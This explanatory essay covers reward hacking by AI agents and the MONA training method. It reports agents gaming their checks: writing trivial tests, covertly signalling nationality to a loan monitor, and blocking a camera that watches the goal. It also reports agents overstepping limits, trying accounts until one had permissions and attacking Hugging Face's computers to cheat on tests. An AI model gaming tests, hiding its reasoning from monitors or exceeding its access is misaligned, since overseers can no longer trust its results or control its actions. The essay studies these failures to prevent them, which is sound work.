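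Hidden tests may improve detection less than one would expect. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden tests helped only slightly, while a language model that read the code was very good at recognising clear cases. Measures collected late, such as whether anybody has to reverse a change within a month or how many faults recur within 30 days, are too slow for a training signal and more useful for checking a finished agent.

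Another recommendation is to vary the measures at random, which seems to be untested as a way of training coding agents. If a designer secretly picks one of four checks at random for each attempt, code that passes only one of the four scores 0.25 on average, and code that passes them all scores 1. Running all four every time and averaging the results would give the same average scores, so the main benefit of picking at random is running fewer checks. An army officer may not have time to learn how to manipulate a new measure before the next one arrives, but an agent in training meets each measure thousands of times and can learn to exploit them all. If it can tell which check is coming, it can prepare a different trick for each.

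Finally, analysts should "red team" a measure by having people attack it before anyone depends on it. Developers can look for solutions that earn the full reward without doing the task. METR recommends continuing this work during training by repairing the scoring program, rather than penalising the model, when a monitor catches a cheat. Unlike the penalty in Google's run, the repair removes the advantage of the shortcut whether or not the model mentions it.

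Monitors miss some cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, language models detected 86 to 89% of it on short problems but only 42 to 65% on the longer ones. Blocking one way of cheating can also lead agents to try others. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain uses of GitHub. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Rogero finds general agreement that making targets harder to game reduces cheating, but not that it ends it.

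One of the most effective changes, though CNA doesn't list it, is to let agents stop and ask for human help when they find a fault in the task. When Zhong and colleagues tried this on the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The drop in performance on ordinary tasks was fairly small. In training, a reward for stopping could teach an agent to give up whenever a task was hard. A designer could guard against this by mixing in some tasks known to be impossible and rewarding the agent for stopping only on those.

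## MONA: rewarding steps that an overseer approves

An agent rewarded for results can get them by means that nobody would approve. The StateForge agent left the hotel's records exactly as requested, but it did so by trying one account after another until it found one with the right permissions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent trained to make money that discovers it can email people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. A scanner for malicious code might catch this, but an agent that loses reward for each alarm may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

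The alternative is to reward actions that an overseer considers sensible, whatever they lead to. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, does this and also stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. In three small experiments, it prevented exploits that ordinary training produced. However, an agent trained this way is unlikely to learn a good strategy if its overseer can't see why the strategy is good.

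### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022) proposes building AI systems by splitting long tasks into steps that people understand and supervising each step. They wrote it for Ought, the organisation that built the research assistant Elicit. The essay argues that people often trust work before they have seen its result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. An outcome-based business adviser would learn from the returns on past decisions, while a process-based one would learn to make decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has studied them carefully.

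One argument for rewarding approved steps is that many important tasks have no result to reward. For example, nobody can score a forecast of a vaccine's effects over thirty years in time to train on it. The safety argument is that a capable enough system will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is an easier way to raise a proxy than doing the work.

A person's opinion of a step is also a proxy, so the safety argument depends on people judging one understandable step more reliably than the result of a long task. Ought concedes that designers can almost always improve any single metric by training the whole system on it. Readers replied that companies would therefore face strong pressure to train this way, and that Ought might get more from its limited human supervision by using it to specify outcomes better.

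### Right answers from wrong steps

Researchers first compared the two approaches in mathematics, where they could check both answers and steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate people's full solutions. Each then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a judge, a second model that scored the solutions.

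| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Judge trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Judge trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Judge trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced about the same number of right answers, but the model trained on final answers more often reached them by faulty reasoning. In one solution, it correctly found that a man needs 12 face masks after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The figures for wrong steps are rough, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both human raters had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one were enough.

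The judge trained on answers agreed with human labels for correct steps 85% of the time, but with labels for correct answers only 77%. When Uesato and colleagues trained the model on that judge's scores instead of on final answers, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics, so a reward for answers also favours good steps. The researchers expected this to be less true outside mathematics, since an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

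*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and far more human labour. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A judge based on GPT-4 learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each problem solved 78.2% of the test problems, against 72.4% with a judge trained on final answers and 69.6% by majority vote. The two judges learned from different solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

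Lightman and colleagues did not use the judge's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result therefore shows that step labels produce a better judge of ordinary solutions, but not how accurately that judge would score solutions from a model trained to get high scores from it.

### Why reasoning models came to use outcome rewards

By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero for correct final answers and for using the required format, without judging its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reports that the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek had also tried judges of individual steps but abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and they concluded that a learned judge inevitably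 leads to reward hacking.

Outcome rewards then became the usual way to train models on mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that step judges are unnecessary where a program can check the answer, but that outcome rewards may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. DeepSeek had also rejected learned judges of final answers for reasoning tasks, so it was partly choosing fixed rules over learned judges. One drawback of this choice was that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. In the next model, DeepSeek rewarded consistent language even though this slightly lowered performance.

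Later work has confirmed DeepSeek's worry about learned judges. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly on step judges can exploit the judges' quirks without reasoning any better. Some researchers now use formal checks instead. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks steps against rules written in code. No such program can check whether a support agent should restart a server. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that, for agents, designers usually have to estimate a step's value from the eventual outcome, which brings the outcome back into the reward.

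### How MONA works

Rewarding good steps does not by itself prevent exploits, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for the whole episode. A poor early step can still pay if it leads to a large reward later. MONA breaks this link:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, scores the action by how useful it looks for the rest of the job, without seeing what it leads to.
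3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to this score and any immediate reward.
4. The agent carries on from the new situation, and nothing it earns later affects how training treats the earlier action.

In ordinary training, the agent's action at step i should maximise the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ is the discount factor. Under MONA it should maximise only

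rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's approval. The full name, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes this combination. The training is short-sighted, and any foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose the support agent first chooses a test for a printer repair and then does the repair, earning 1 point if the printer passes. One test is to print a page, which the printer passes after half of the agent's repairs. The other is to check whether the printer responds on the network, which a broken printer also does. The overseer checks only that the test is technically valid and gives either choice 0.5.

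| Test chosen | Approval | Average reward for the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test page | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Network check | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training compares the totals, so the agent learns to choose the network check. MONA compares 0.5 with 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by choosing the network check, even though the overseer has not noticed the exploit. If the overseer sees that a test page is slightly more useful and gives it 0.6, the MONA agent learns to print one, while the ordinary agent still prefers the network check, by 1.5 to 1.1. But if the overseer gives the network check 0.6 instead because it is quicker, MONA trains the agent to use it.

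Approval resembles the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, since both estimate how far a step advances the job. But MONA is designed to change which policy is best. Adding rewards based on a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so an exploit that was best before stays best.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary training the same rewards in each experiment, so that only the flow of later rewards differed.

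In the coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct and valid, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned lower rewards but wrote better code. The pattern held over ten training runs of each kind, although the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve.

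In the second experiment, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the agent described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income.

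The monitor detected almost no use of nationality, yet the ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using it, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities. The MONA agent scored about as well as an honest agent could, and switching the nationalities did not affect its performance. The monitor probably did not cause the ordinary agent's concealment, because the agent still hid its use of nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it. Perhaps the model already tended to avoid the subject.

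In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn at least 1.5 points within the 50-move limit, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1. The researchers calculated approval from a policy that behaved as intended. An agent trained with MONA left the camera alone, while one trained to look far enough ahead blocked it. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but they could still find a range of look-ahead lengths in which it did well without blocking the camera.

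*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a neural-network version, taken from data released with the original work. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent exploited the camera in 0.0% of episodes and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

These results are clear, but they come from settings built to contain a particular exploit. Two of the three settings had only two steps, and the perfect approval in the third came from a solution the researchers already had. A company training an agent on unfamiliar work would face longer tasks and have no such solution.

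### Approval must not depend on results

Showing an overseer what an action led to can bring the exploit back, even though it might seem to make the overseer better informed. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and using the result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy responded to that tone even though no one had trained it to.

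Predictions can also let results influence approval. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. The safest overseer rewards an action only if it would help the overseer finish the job personally, but this is also the most restrictive approach. The researchers usually prefer an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be to the agent.

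This rule is almost the reverse of the advice in military assessment, where staffs are supposed to look at what changed. A company could still measure how many faults return within 30 days to check whether its overseer approves the right repairs. But if the company automatically adjusted approval to match that figure, the agent could again gain from anything that lowered recorded faults, such as making tickets hard to reopen.

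Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned version, using two simple models that predicted intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent was never observed cheating but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The result does suggest that building a good overseer may be harder than applying the rest of the method.

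### What approval costs

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A human overseer would probably have scored it low, so a MONA agent would have learned not to play it. How much performance MONA loses depends on how good the overseer is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would get by finishing the job from that point, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert on average. It would play perfectly if the overseer knew the best continuation, but few overseers know that much. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where someone can reward low power consumption without knowing how to lay out a chip, but judging each step of the layout takes an expert.

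The agent can also gain by persuading the overseer, because MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence later rewards but not its incentive to make the current action look good. Letting the agent explain each action gives the overseer more information, but it also makes it easier for the agent to mislead. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers. Shorter steps leave less room for these exploits but require more judgments. StateForge's reference runs average 69 calls, and approving every call in a run of that length takes 69 judgments, while an outcome reward takes one.

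If the overseer judges by appearances, its approval rewards the agent for looking competent. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model by rewarding surface features of its answers. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and avoided committing itself. The share of answers in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the whole fall in accuracy. A score meant to detect empty expertise failed to do so. The study did not test MONA, but MONA would not have helped because each answer was a single step.

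In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too limited in use to justify the loss of performance. They recommended trying better monitoring first, and using MONA where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. Their advice against using MONA is harder to justify now that OpenAI's models have attacked another company's computers, apparently to cheat on a test. But nobody has yet shown that MONA works on agents that capable.

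### Approving a step is different from counting it

A reward for closed tickets is the same for every closure, but an overseer can approve a restart when a printer has frozen and reject it when the fault is in the network. Approval is therefore a forecast of an action's effect, made before anyone can observe that effect, and is not quite a measure of performance or a measure of effectiveness.

If training adds up approval across steps, it can still reward the agent for the number of steps it takes. An agent that earns 0.5 for each sensible step would get 2 points for fixing a fault in four steps and 10 for fixing it in twenty, like the bicycle that earned points on every lap. MONA avoids this by not crediting earlier steps with approval given to later ones, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging the job.

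An agent trained with MONA can still waste time if the overseer approves steps that are merely reasonable. Early in Lightman and colleagues' project, people labelled several possible next steps at a time, and each solution continued from an accepted step chosen at random. Solutions often got stuck in long series of reasonable remarks that made little progress. The labelling rules gave the top mark only to steps that also moved towards the solution. An overseer for MONA needs a similar rule and has to know the subject well enough to apply it.

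### Orders that leave the method open

Mission-type orders, which Mattis preferred to effects-based planning, state a purpose and let subordinates choose the method. An agent trained with MONA can also act without asking permission, even though an overseer judges its every action during training. It is like an officer whose instructors criticised each decision in exercises before he took command of a unit.

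The comparison between an officer and an AI agent fails because the officer already knows the laws of war and can ask what his commander meant. A commander who orders him to stop rocket fire does not need to forbid every atrocity that might stop it. An outcome reward contains no such limits unless the designer includes them, and an agent trained with MONA learns them only as far as the overseer recognises bad steps.

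Commanders also leave the method open because the officer on the spot often knows more than headquarters. An agent may also know more than its overseer, but MONA gives it little reason to use that knowledge. For example, an agent might work out from thousands of log entries that a server nobody suspected is causing a printer's repeated failures. An overseer who can't follow the reasoning may score the correct repair as a mistake.
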